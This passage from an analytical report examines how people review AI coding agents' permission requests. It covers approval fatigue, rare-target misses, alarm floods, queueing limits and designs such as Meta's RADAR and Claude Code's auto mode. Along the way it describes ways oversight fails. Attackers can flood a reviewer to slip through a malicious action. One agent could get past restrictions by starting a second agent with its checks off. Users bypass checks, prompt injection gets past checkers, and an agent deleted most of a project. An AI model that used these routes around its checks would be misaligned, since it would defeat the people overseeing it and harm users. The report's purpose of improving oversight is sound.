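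| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without approving the code or requesting changes. The change is smaller between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, where the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show that anyone read more slowly.

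Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern best. The main rival explanation is that the code got better, in which case approving more of it was correct. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. Several of their checks bear on this question:

- Approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose. This argues against a general slide into leniency, but it is also what improving agents would produce.
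- The size of pull requests stayed about the same, so agents weren't submitting smaller changes. Their code could still have contained fewer mistakes.
- A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. But for any one reviewer, both rise together, and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which makes them hard to separate.
- Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues see this as falling effort, since a reviewer who had merely gained trust could approve more and still inspect closely. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults also has less to comment on.

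The study therefore shows that reviewers' behavior changed, but not that they missed more defects. To find out whether they did, someone would have to count the defects in the code they approved early and late.

### Why reviewers miss rare problems

Psychologists can control what people see in an experiment, which makes it easier to separate the causes of poor attention. One cause is the rarity of what people are looking for. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target and found that they missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30–40%.

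Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets were rare, mostly 2–5% of cases, with one where they appeared about half the time. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell a target from its surroundings, but it made them demand much stronger evidence before reporting one. Their standard of evidence shifted by 1.80 standard deviations toward answering that no target was there.

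The true shift may be smaller, because less precise studies tended to report larger shifts, which often means that weak results went unpublished. But the direction was consistent, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The shift was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Approving an agent's command may have a similar effect, since the reviewer sees it run without visible problems and takes this as confirmation that it was safe.

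Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a screening service. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Because the scans were the same, the difference can't be due to the cancers being harder to see in the clinic.

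The effect may be even stronger for the rarest targets. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an agent asked for approval of every action and one in 1,000 was harmful, the harmful actions would fall in the rarest group.

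Rarer targets are not always missed more often. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such rise, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. This suggests that a clear prompt could reduce misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and linked misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts.

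Reading a shell command differs from searching a picture, so these miss rates don't transfer directly. The change in the standard of evidence is more likely to transfer, because approving a command is also a yes-or-no judgment.

### When too many requests compete

A high volume of requests can reduce the attention each one gets, even if every request matters, because each takes time from the others. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. Their software displayed reminders, such as one for a vaccine that was due, usually when they opened a patient's record. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders.

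Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept about 10% after two more per visit. But the number of patients and visits per year made no difference. Acceptance seems to fall because clinicians have to divide their attention among reminders that arrive together, and a long day's work may matter less. If this holds for reviews of agent actions, reviewers would judge ten requests less well if they arrived together than if they were spread over an afternoon.

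The study only observed clinicians, so other differences between them could explain part of the link. A randomized trial that Ancker and colleagues cite provides better evidence of cause. In it, health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text, and each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. The trial measured memory, not whether people acted correctly.

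Ancker and colleagues also tested whether a reminder loses its effect simply because people get used to it. They tracked six new reminders and found no general decline. Only a flu vaccine reminder lost its effect after an early peak, probably because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere. In an earlier study, however, responses to an alert about recruiting patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Familiarity may therefore reduce responses to some alerts but not others.

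### When most warnings are needless

People also learn how far they can trust a warning, and intensive care staff have many reasons for distrust. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in 77 beds over 31 days, a total of 2,558,760. Most were silent messages, but the monitors sounded 187 alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

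Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Similarly, a trigger for reviewing an agent's actions may correctly flag a deletion as irreversible when the user no longer needs the file.

Drew and colleagues measured the alarms but not how nurses responded to them. They describe a death in 2010 that followed several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects. In some cases, staff ignored the alarms or turned them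 off.

Ancker and colleagues found a similar pattern with repeated reminders, which they used as a rough measure of useless warnings. They counted a reminder as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. For every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% if they had accepted it.

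Many of those dismissals were probably correct, because a clinician may have information about the patient that the software lacks. An acceptance rate therefore has the same weakness as an approval rate for agent actions. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterward. Removing alerts that people nearly always override lowers the override rate by itself, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the pharmacists paid more attention.

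### Telling the causes apart

Rarity, volume and learned distrust call for different tests.

| Cause | What makes it worse | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | A smaller share of requests is harmful | Keep the number of requests the same and change the harmful share |
| Volume | More requests arrive per hour, or at once | Keep the harmful share the same and change the number |
| Learned distrust | Earlier warnings proved needless | Keep both the same and change how many harmless requests carry a warning |

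Rarity and distrust are easy to confuse because when few requests are harmful, a high share of alarms are false. Rarity affects even people who inspect every case with no alarm to alert them, as radiologists do in screening, while distrust requires a signal that people have learned to ignore. A permission prompt can involve both, especially if it looks the same for a file listing and a mass deletion.

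Anthropic's experiment can't separate the possible causes of missed dangerous requests. By the 50th prompt, a tester had seen more requests, gone longer without a dangerous one, and had more reason to think the prompts were needless. The low catch rate early in the sessions is hard to explain by the number of prompts already seen in the session, but testers may have brought habits from their ordinary work.

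A stricter trigger also worsens all three causes at once. In the earlier example of Anthropic's two-stage checker, dropping the second stage would give reviewers 18 times as many stops, and one in 90 would be justified instead of one in six. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models when the resulting drop in review quality reduces safety by more than the extra stops improve it.

### How many alarms one person should get

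Chemical plants and refineries have formal targets for the number of alarms an operator receives. The main documents are the standards ISA 18.2 and IEC 62682, and guide 191, *Alarm Systems*, from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. EEMUA published the guide's fourth edition in 2024. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles targets from the standards and the guide's third edition.

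| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes in steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

A flood begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when the rate drops below 5. The average target is based on the time an operator is expected to need to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond, not on a measured catch rate.

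Many plants exceed these targets. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* reports that thousands of alarms a day are common in the chemical industry. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where explosions in 1998 killed two people and injured eight. Investigators found, among other problems, that operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or 2 to 3 every 10 minutes, and routinely ignored them. During one incident, they received 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

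Applied directly to agents, the average target would allow one reviewer 48 requests in an eight-hour day. The 580 held actions in the earlier example would arrive at about 12 every 10 minutes, a flood that lasts all day. Meeting the target would take about 12 reviewers. Even if a perfect trigger held only the 80 irreversible actions, one reviewer would receive more requests than the target allows.

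The IChemE Safety Centre warns that other industries need to adjust the numbers. An agent's reviewer doesn't have to repair a plant and watch it recover. If a review takes two minutes, the same reasoning allows 5 requests every 10 minutes, or 240 a day, so three people could handle the 580 requests. That assumes they do nothing else, but a programmer who supervises an agent usually has other work. A manageable rate also doesn't solve rarity or distrust, because a reviewer who has time may still stop reading if only one request in 90 matters.

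The guidance also sets a target of about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high. A plant with many more high-priority alarms than that is either grossly unsafe or has badly assigned priorities. Under the same target, 29 of 580 held actions would be high priority. A fail-closed trigger that labeled every unclassifiable action high-risk would put at least 500 in the top class, and the label would no longer help a reviewer decide what to read first. The trigger can avoid this by assigning priority separately from the decision to hold. An unfamiliar command that can affect only a scratch folder would still wait for approval, but behind a request to delete a production database.

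## When does a strict default slow work or reduce safety?

A strict default can cause long delays even when reviewers have idle time. Suppose one reviewer clears 20 cases an hour, or one every three minutes on average. If 10 cases arrive per hour, the average case takes 6 minutes from arrival to decision. If 19 arrive, it takes 60 minutes, even though the reviewer is idle 5% of the time.

These figures come from the simplest model in queueing theory, in which cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and one reviewer handles them in order. The model also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (μ − λ), where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can clear per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. At 19 arrivals an hour, the reviewer has spare capacity for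 only one more case an hour, so a backlog from a busy spell takes hours to clear.

The result depends on these assumptions. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average at 19 arrivals would fall to about 31 minutes. If many agents ran into the same rule at once, the average would rise. The model applies when many agents share a reviewer or when agents continue with other work while they wait, but not when a single agent stops work until it gets an answer, because that agent never has more than one request waiting.

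*SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents, uses a version of this model with several reviewers. Widening the trigger increases arrivals, so designers have to choose the trigger and the number of reviewers together. At 19 arrivals an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average time from 60 minutes to about 4.

The framework also sets a time limit for each kind of held action, and the system refuses the action if nobody answers in time. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager. The table shows what would happen in the one-reviewer model if the system refused every case that the reviewer hadn't opened within 10 minutes.

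| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision, no limit | Share refused, 10-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 5% |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 11% |
| 19 | 60 minutes | 17% |
| 30 | Keeps growing | 36% |

The limit keeps the wait short, but the system refuses these cases without anyone looking at them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer instead. When requests exceed it, the system must slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers. Each option takes time or money, but none lets an action through without review.

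### When a wider trigger stops less harm

Widening a trigger can also reduce the amount of harm that review prevents. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. A narrow trigger holds 80 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones. A reviewer who catches 17% of harmful actions stops about 1.4 of them. A wide trigger holds 580 actions, including all 10 harmful ones, but the overloaded reviewer now catches only 5% and stops 0.5. (The two catch rates are the ones Anthropic measured early in a session and after 50 or more prompts.)

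The general rule uses the trigger's recall, which is the share of harmful actions that it holds, or 1 minus its miss rate.

harmful actions stopped = number of harmful actions × recall × catch rate

Widening the trigger helps only if the new product of recall and catch rate is larger than the old one:

new recall / old recall > old catch rate / new catch rate

Recall therefore has to rise by a larger factor than the catch rate falls. In the example, recall rises by a factor of 1.25, from 80% to 100%, while the catch rate falls by a factor of 3.4.

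Widening a trigger that already has high recall gains little, because recall can't exceed 100%. Even if widening raises recall from 80% to 100%, the reviewer stops fewer harmful actions overall once the catch rate drops below 13.6%. But if the narrow trigger held only 2 of the 10 harmful actions, widening it could raise recall from 20% to 100%. The overloaded reviewer would then stop an average of 0.5 harmful actions, compared with 0.34 under the narrow trigger.

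The example exaggerates the difference because it treats the reviewer as tired from the first prompt. Suppose instead the reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% after that. The catch rate then averages 12.5% over 80 prompts and 6% over 580, so the reviewer stops 1.0 harmful actions with the narrow trigger and 0.6 with the wide one. Anthropic didn't compare two triggers, so the real difference could be smaller or larger.

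In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan simulated the same tradeoff with 125 agent actions, 83 of which needed approval or a block. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each additional review until it reaches 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is reviewed |
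|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything is worse in all three cases, but this follows from the assumed fatigue. The simulation doesn't show how quickly real reviewers tire.

An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. A second simulation tested this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the trigger held 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the trigger held 26%, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. The success rate eventually reached about 80% with either trigger. The comparison assumes that the looser trigger still flags the malicious action.

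*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which monitors looked for covert misbehavior by an agent. Having people review only selected cases improved detection by about 15% over having them review every case, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Ordinary mistakes by coding agents may be easier or harder to select for review than deliberate misbehavior.

### Refusing what nobody has time to read

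The system stops more harm if it refuses held actions by default instead of passing them all to a tired person. Suppose the wide trigger holds the same 580 actions, but the reviewer sees only 50 of them, chosen at random, and the system refuses the other 530. About nine of the 10 harmful actions would be among those refused, and the total stopped would be about 9.3 instead of 0.6. Widening the trigger now stops more harm whenever it raises recall, because the system stops every harmful action it refuses.

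The system would also refuse about 520 acceptable actions, and that work would be lost. If each of these refusals costs $10, stopping each additional harmful action costs about $600, and if each costs $1,000, it costs about $60,000. Hossain and colleagues' monitor involved a similar trade-off when records were missing, and it left more harmless tasks unfinished.

A time limit alone doesn't secure the benefit of refusal, because the system then refuses an action only when nobody answers in time, and a tired reviewer may click "allow" within seconds. The system also has to cap the number of requests each person receives and refuse the rest.

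### How people escape strict defaults

People who find a default too strict often turn it off. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. That share grew by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had one of the broad rules described earlier. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks altogether.

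Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is weaker evidence that users are avoiding the strict default, because someone may click "don't ask again" for a harmless command that lists files. Some sessions in bypass mode may also run in isolated environments, where an agent can do little damage.

OpenAI found similar behavior among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by prompts switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed the agent to start a second Codex agent with checks turned off, so the first agent could bypass any restriction by delegating the work.

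New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The difference may partly reflect justified trust, since users learn which tasks the agent handles well.

Bypassing adds another factor to the formula:

harmful actions stopped = number of harmful actions × share not bypassing checks × recall × catch rate

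Suppose a narrow trigger has 80% recall and nobody bypasses it, while a wide trigger has 100% recall but people bypass it in a quarter of sessions. If harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, the wide trigger catches only 75% of them, fewer than the narrow one, even if reviewers never tire. Refusing by default doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse by giving people another reason to turn the checks off.

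Some people who turned checks off later lost files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that users had enabled automatic approval in 80 of 290 reports of agents misusing files. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These reports don't show how much automatic approval adds to the risk. The 80 cases involving automatic approval make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. If those sessions were typical, automatic approval would be about as common in the reports as in ordinary use. But the two percentages aren't really comparable, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and 83 of them describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm.

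### Why people click "allow"

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their permission decisions and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 33.6% reported skimming, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

The interviewees gave several reasons. Some had seen so many similar requests that they stopped reading them, and others were in a hurry to deliver something. One complained that prompts defeated the goal of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Several paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, which can be sensible if the sandbox keeps any damage inside it.

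About 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 22.4% said they refused blanket permissions. But people may overestimate how careful they are, and the low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests that extra attention to dangerous-looking requests is less reliable than the survey implies. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited largely through professional contacts and social media.

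Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference. Suppose a fatigued user approves 40 deletions without reading them, and the tool then learns to allow deletions automatically. That rule is permanent, so it will still apply when the user is rested.

### The altitude warning at Guam

On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 crashed into a hill about three miles from the airport in Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. A warning system on the ground could have alerted air traffic controllers about a minute before the crash, but the FAA had restricted it to stop nuisance alarms.

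The system compared each aircraft's altitude with the terrain and the approach path. If an aircraft was too low, or soon would be, controllers saw a warning on their radar display and heard an alarm. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the system was installed in 1990 and originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles of Guam's radar.

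In March 1993, FAA staff prepared new settings that suppressed all warnings within 54 nautical miles. That left warnings active only in a ring one mile wide, about 3.6% of the original area and none of it near the airport. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes the change as temporary, until staff found a better way to deal with the alarms. There was no record of the agreement to make the change.

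The settings took effect in February 1995. That July, FAA evaluators noted that the warnings were suppressed, but classed this as information that required no action. A software update in April 1996 kept the same settings. Another evaluation in April 1997 didn't mention the restriction. By the time of the crash, the temporary measure had been in force for two and a half years.

On the night of the crash, the part of the landing system that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The captain had to descend in steps based on the distance to a radio beacon, but went below two of the minimum altitudes. A simulation after the crash showed that the unrestricted warning system would have sounded an alarm 64 seconds before impact.

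That alarm would have sounded at the approach control center, whose controller had already handed the flight over to the airport tower. The controller would have had to call the tower, which would then have radioed the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for the warning to reach the crew and for them to avoid the hill.

There was probably enough time to act, but it is less certain that everyone would have done so. The approach controller was supposed to keep watching the flight but didn't. A separate radar system displayed a silent warning 6 seconds before impact, which the controller didn't notice. In the cockpit, the crew responded slowly to automated altitude calls, and the first officer answered a warning about the rate of descent with "sink rate okay". An audible alarm on the ground would have given them another chance.

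The NTSB named the crew's errors as the probable cause. It listed the captain's fatigue, Korean Air's training, and the FAA's restriction and poor management of the warning system as contributing factors. The restriction removed one of the last safeguards against the crew's mistakes, but it didn't cause the crash by itself.

The FAA restored full coverage 17 days later, once somebody had made it a priority to adjust the settings and reduce false alarms. Controllers still received about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or one every 80 minutes, which is far fewer than the target of about one every 10 minutes for operators in chemical plants. Nobody could document how many alarms there had been before the restriction, so it isn't clear whether controllers could have coped with the original system.

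The FAA then checked the system at all 193 sites that had it. Test flights found another, previously unknown area of suppressed warnings in Florence, South Carolina. A suppressed alarm is hard to notice because it looks the same as a working alarm when nothing is wrong. The same is true of a blanket allow-rule that a programmer adds to finish one task and then forgets.

### Precision against recall

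One way to keep people from turning off a checker is to make it raise fewer false alarms, even if it misses more problems. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) favored precision (the share of comments that are correct) over recall (the share of bugs caught) for an AI reviewer that comments on proposed code, because people bypass a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome".

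Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments, which suggests that they were reading them. Trębacz and colleagues describe the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is therefore worth making if

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking a warning costs $5 and a false alarm costs another $10. A warning about a bug that would cost $200 is worthwhile if it is correct at least 7% of the time. A warning about an action that would destroy $100,000 of data is worthwhile even if it is correct only once in about 6,700 times. Precision therefore matters more for small, repairable problems, and recall matters more for large, permanent losses.

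This calculation leaves out the risk that false alarms lead people to turn off the checker. Suppose one false alarm in 1,000 leads someone to turn off a checker that would have prevented another $20,000 of losses. Each false alarm then costs an additional $20. The comment about the $200 bug now has to be correct 15% of the time, while the warning about the $100,000 loss has to be correct only about once in 2,900 times. The risk of people turning off the checker is a reason to make warnings more precise, but it doesn't outweigh a $100,000 loss.

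A programmer can fix a missed bug if it turns up later in testing, but a deleted file may be gone for good. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* where the chance of recovery was known, 40% of the damage was unrecoverable and 31% was easy to undo. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they fixed in a minute, so the unrecoverable share may be lower in ordinary use. Backups can't undo some kinds of harm, such as a leaked password.

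*SARC* sets a different balance for each kind of rule. Rules against unacceptable violations should allow more false blocks. The strictness of a rule that sends cases to a person should depend on how many cases that person can handle. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for code review. Its automated checks favor recall during training, when no programmer has to read the results.

The 500 additional actions that the wide trigger holds, only 2 of which are harmful, show why the two kinds of rule need different settings. If each review costs $5 and each delay costs $10, sending all 500 to a reviewer who catches every harmful action pays off when a harmful action would cost more than about $3,700. If the reviewer catches only 5% of harmful actions, that threshold rises to about $75,000, even before counting the attention diverted from other requests. Refusing all 500 pays off when a harmful action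 would cost more than about $2,500 if each needless refusal costs $10, or more than about $249,000 if each costs $1,000.

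## Which designs cut the number of reviews without letting more harm through?

An operator can safely drop a review if it would have caught almost nothing, or if another safeguard catches the same harm. Most designs for reducing reviews rely on one of these conditions. Showing that a design lets through no additional harm is much harder than showing that it saves reviews.

### Exempting sources with a good record

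Meta's RADAR system lets some code changes skip human review if they come from a source with a clean record (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Meta built it because reviewers could not keep up. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that people reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Many of the changes come from runbooks, stored instructions that an AI agent follows for a routine job such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies for the exemption only if, over the past 60 days, its changes caused no production incidents and people rarely rejected or undid them. It also needs a minimum number of past changes. Meta caps the number of changes each runbook can make without review at between 10 and 2,000 a day, and permanently bars some runbooks.

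Each change from a qualifying runbook then has to pass three layers:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as open-source projects and code that falls under financial reporting law.
2. A statistical model ranks changes by how likely they are to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 20% pass, but for runbooks with strong records the safest 50% do.
3. A language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk disqualifies the change.

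A change that fails any of the three layers goes to a person. One that passes all three still waits for a set period, during which a person can reject it.

This fail-closed rule has exceptions. If a tool rewrites code by fixed rules, without AI, Meta can approve the tool once, and its changes then skip the last two layers. One part of the company also set its risk cutoff so loosely that the cutoff has almost no effect on automated changes.

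RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them (62%), meaning it added them to the company's shared code. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

### How much of RADAR's safety is selection?

Those low rates partly reflect which changes RADAR accepts. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest. A system that accepted only changes with low risk scores would have a low incident rate even if nobody read the code.

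RADAR's effect on harm depends on how often the same changes would have caused incidents under human review. If that rate had been a hundredth of the usual one, RADAR would have doubled the number of incidents, but if it had been a twenty-fifth, RADAR would have halved them. Meta did not assign changes at random, but it could measure the effect by sending a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers.

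RADAR's revert and incident rates may also understate the risk, because they cover all the changes it reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. If none of those ever went into use, they could not have caused an incident, and the rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times as high. They would then be roughly half the usual rate for reverts and 1/31 of the usual rate for incidents.

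Meta later relaxed the risk cutoff from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so the safest half of changes could qualify. RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues write that this did not degrade safety, but they don't report the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for before and after the cutoff moved. The newly eligible changes have higher risk scores, so some increase in incidents would be expected.

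RADAR also reportedly reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%. Easy changes probably close faster under any system, so selection affects this figure too.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. A runbook that has made 300 changes without an incident could still have an incident rate of about 1%, the 95% upper limit. At that rate, a runbook that uses its full cap of 10 changes a day would cause about one incident every 10 days, while one that uses a cap of 2,000 would cause about 20 a day. Low caps therefore matter most when a record is short. An operator should also restart the record when the model behind the agent changes, because the old results came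 from a different system.

Utah is testing a similar arrangement in medicine. An AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterward.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. The sample was small, and the physicians worked with Doctronic's own program. Because they disagreed with about one recommended renewal in 11, the decision to loosen review should depend on the results as well as the number of patients.

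### Putting a checker in the person's place

A checker can remove far more reviews than an exemption for trusted sources, because it can judge any action. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Claude Code's checker did better on plainly dangerous commands. It also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, where serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

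The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyze their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The two percentages include only harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

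The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would appear in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and at least 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, so auto mode could have the higher overall rate. The flagging rates might differ if, for example, the systems flagged sessions in which the checker had blocked a dangerous command.

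Several other biases are possible:

- Cautious users may keep manual approval for work on production systems, where mistakes are more severe. This would make manual approval look worse than it is.
- A user may knowingly approve a risky command that they didn't originally request. If the model rated only the request, it would count any resulting harm as unrequested.
- Auto mode lets agents work for longer, so each session has more chances to go wrong. This would make auto mode look worse than it is.

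The comparison therefore can't show that switching a given user to auto mode would reduce harm by more than half. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If 1% of 10,000 actions touched production, a person would review 100 and the checker would handle the rest.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, agreed in a blog post that the checker is better than constant prompts, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Researchers have defeated such checkers in other tests.

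In the evaluation Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so the test is weak evidence of how much the checker helped. The 720 attacks were 72 scenarios run 10 times each. If each scenario counts once, the 95% upper limit on the share of scenarios that would succeed is about 4%.

Willison prefers to limit the data and tools that an agent can reach. A checker can approve a command that installs a malicious package because the command looks ordinary. If the agent has no access to confidential data, the package can't steal any through the agent.

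### Giving reviewers better evidence

Giving reviewers better evidence can prevent more harm per review. If their catch rate rises from 45% to 76%, the trigger could hold only 60% of the harmful actions for review, and reviewers would still stop as many as before. Hossain and colleagues measured an improvement of about this size.

Four groups of 20 volunteers, recruited through social media, each saw a different display. The first was an ordinary approval prompt. The second added the exact details of the action. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked them in a statement of what the action would do, for example that an attachment contained raw invoice rows. It did not tell participants whether the action broke the user's instructions.

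| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

The benefit of organizing the facts, as opposed to adding them, is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated that organizing the facts reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with either display.

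Approvals of legitimate requests fell by only 5.8 points, less than approvals of unsafe ones, so people did not simply become stricter about every request.

Even that small drop matters when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful. At the rates in the study, reviewers using the best display would stop about 3 more harmful actions than those using the ordinary prompt, but they would also refuse about 580 more good ones, or roughly 190 for each additional harmful action stopped. They would also spend about 47 more hours reading. The display therefore suits a short list of high-stakes requests better than a long list of routine ones.

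A wrong summary can also mislead people. Hossain and colleagues let reviewers open the events behind each statement, but did not test whether people would notice a false statement.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a better display can raise confidence without improving judgment. The paper studied an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps. In the first study, 12 people used the existing record. They and the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to compare the prices of aquarium tickets and annual passes.

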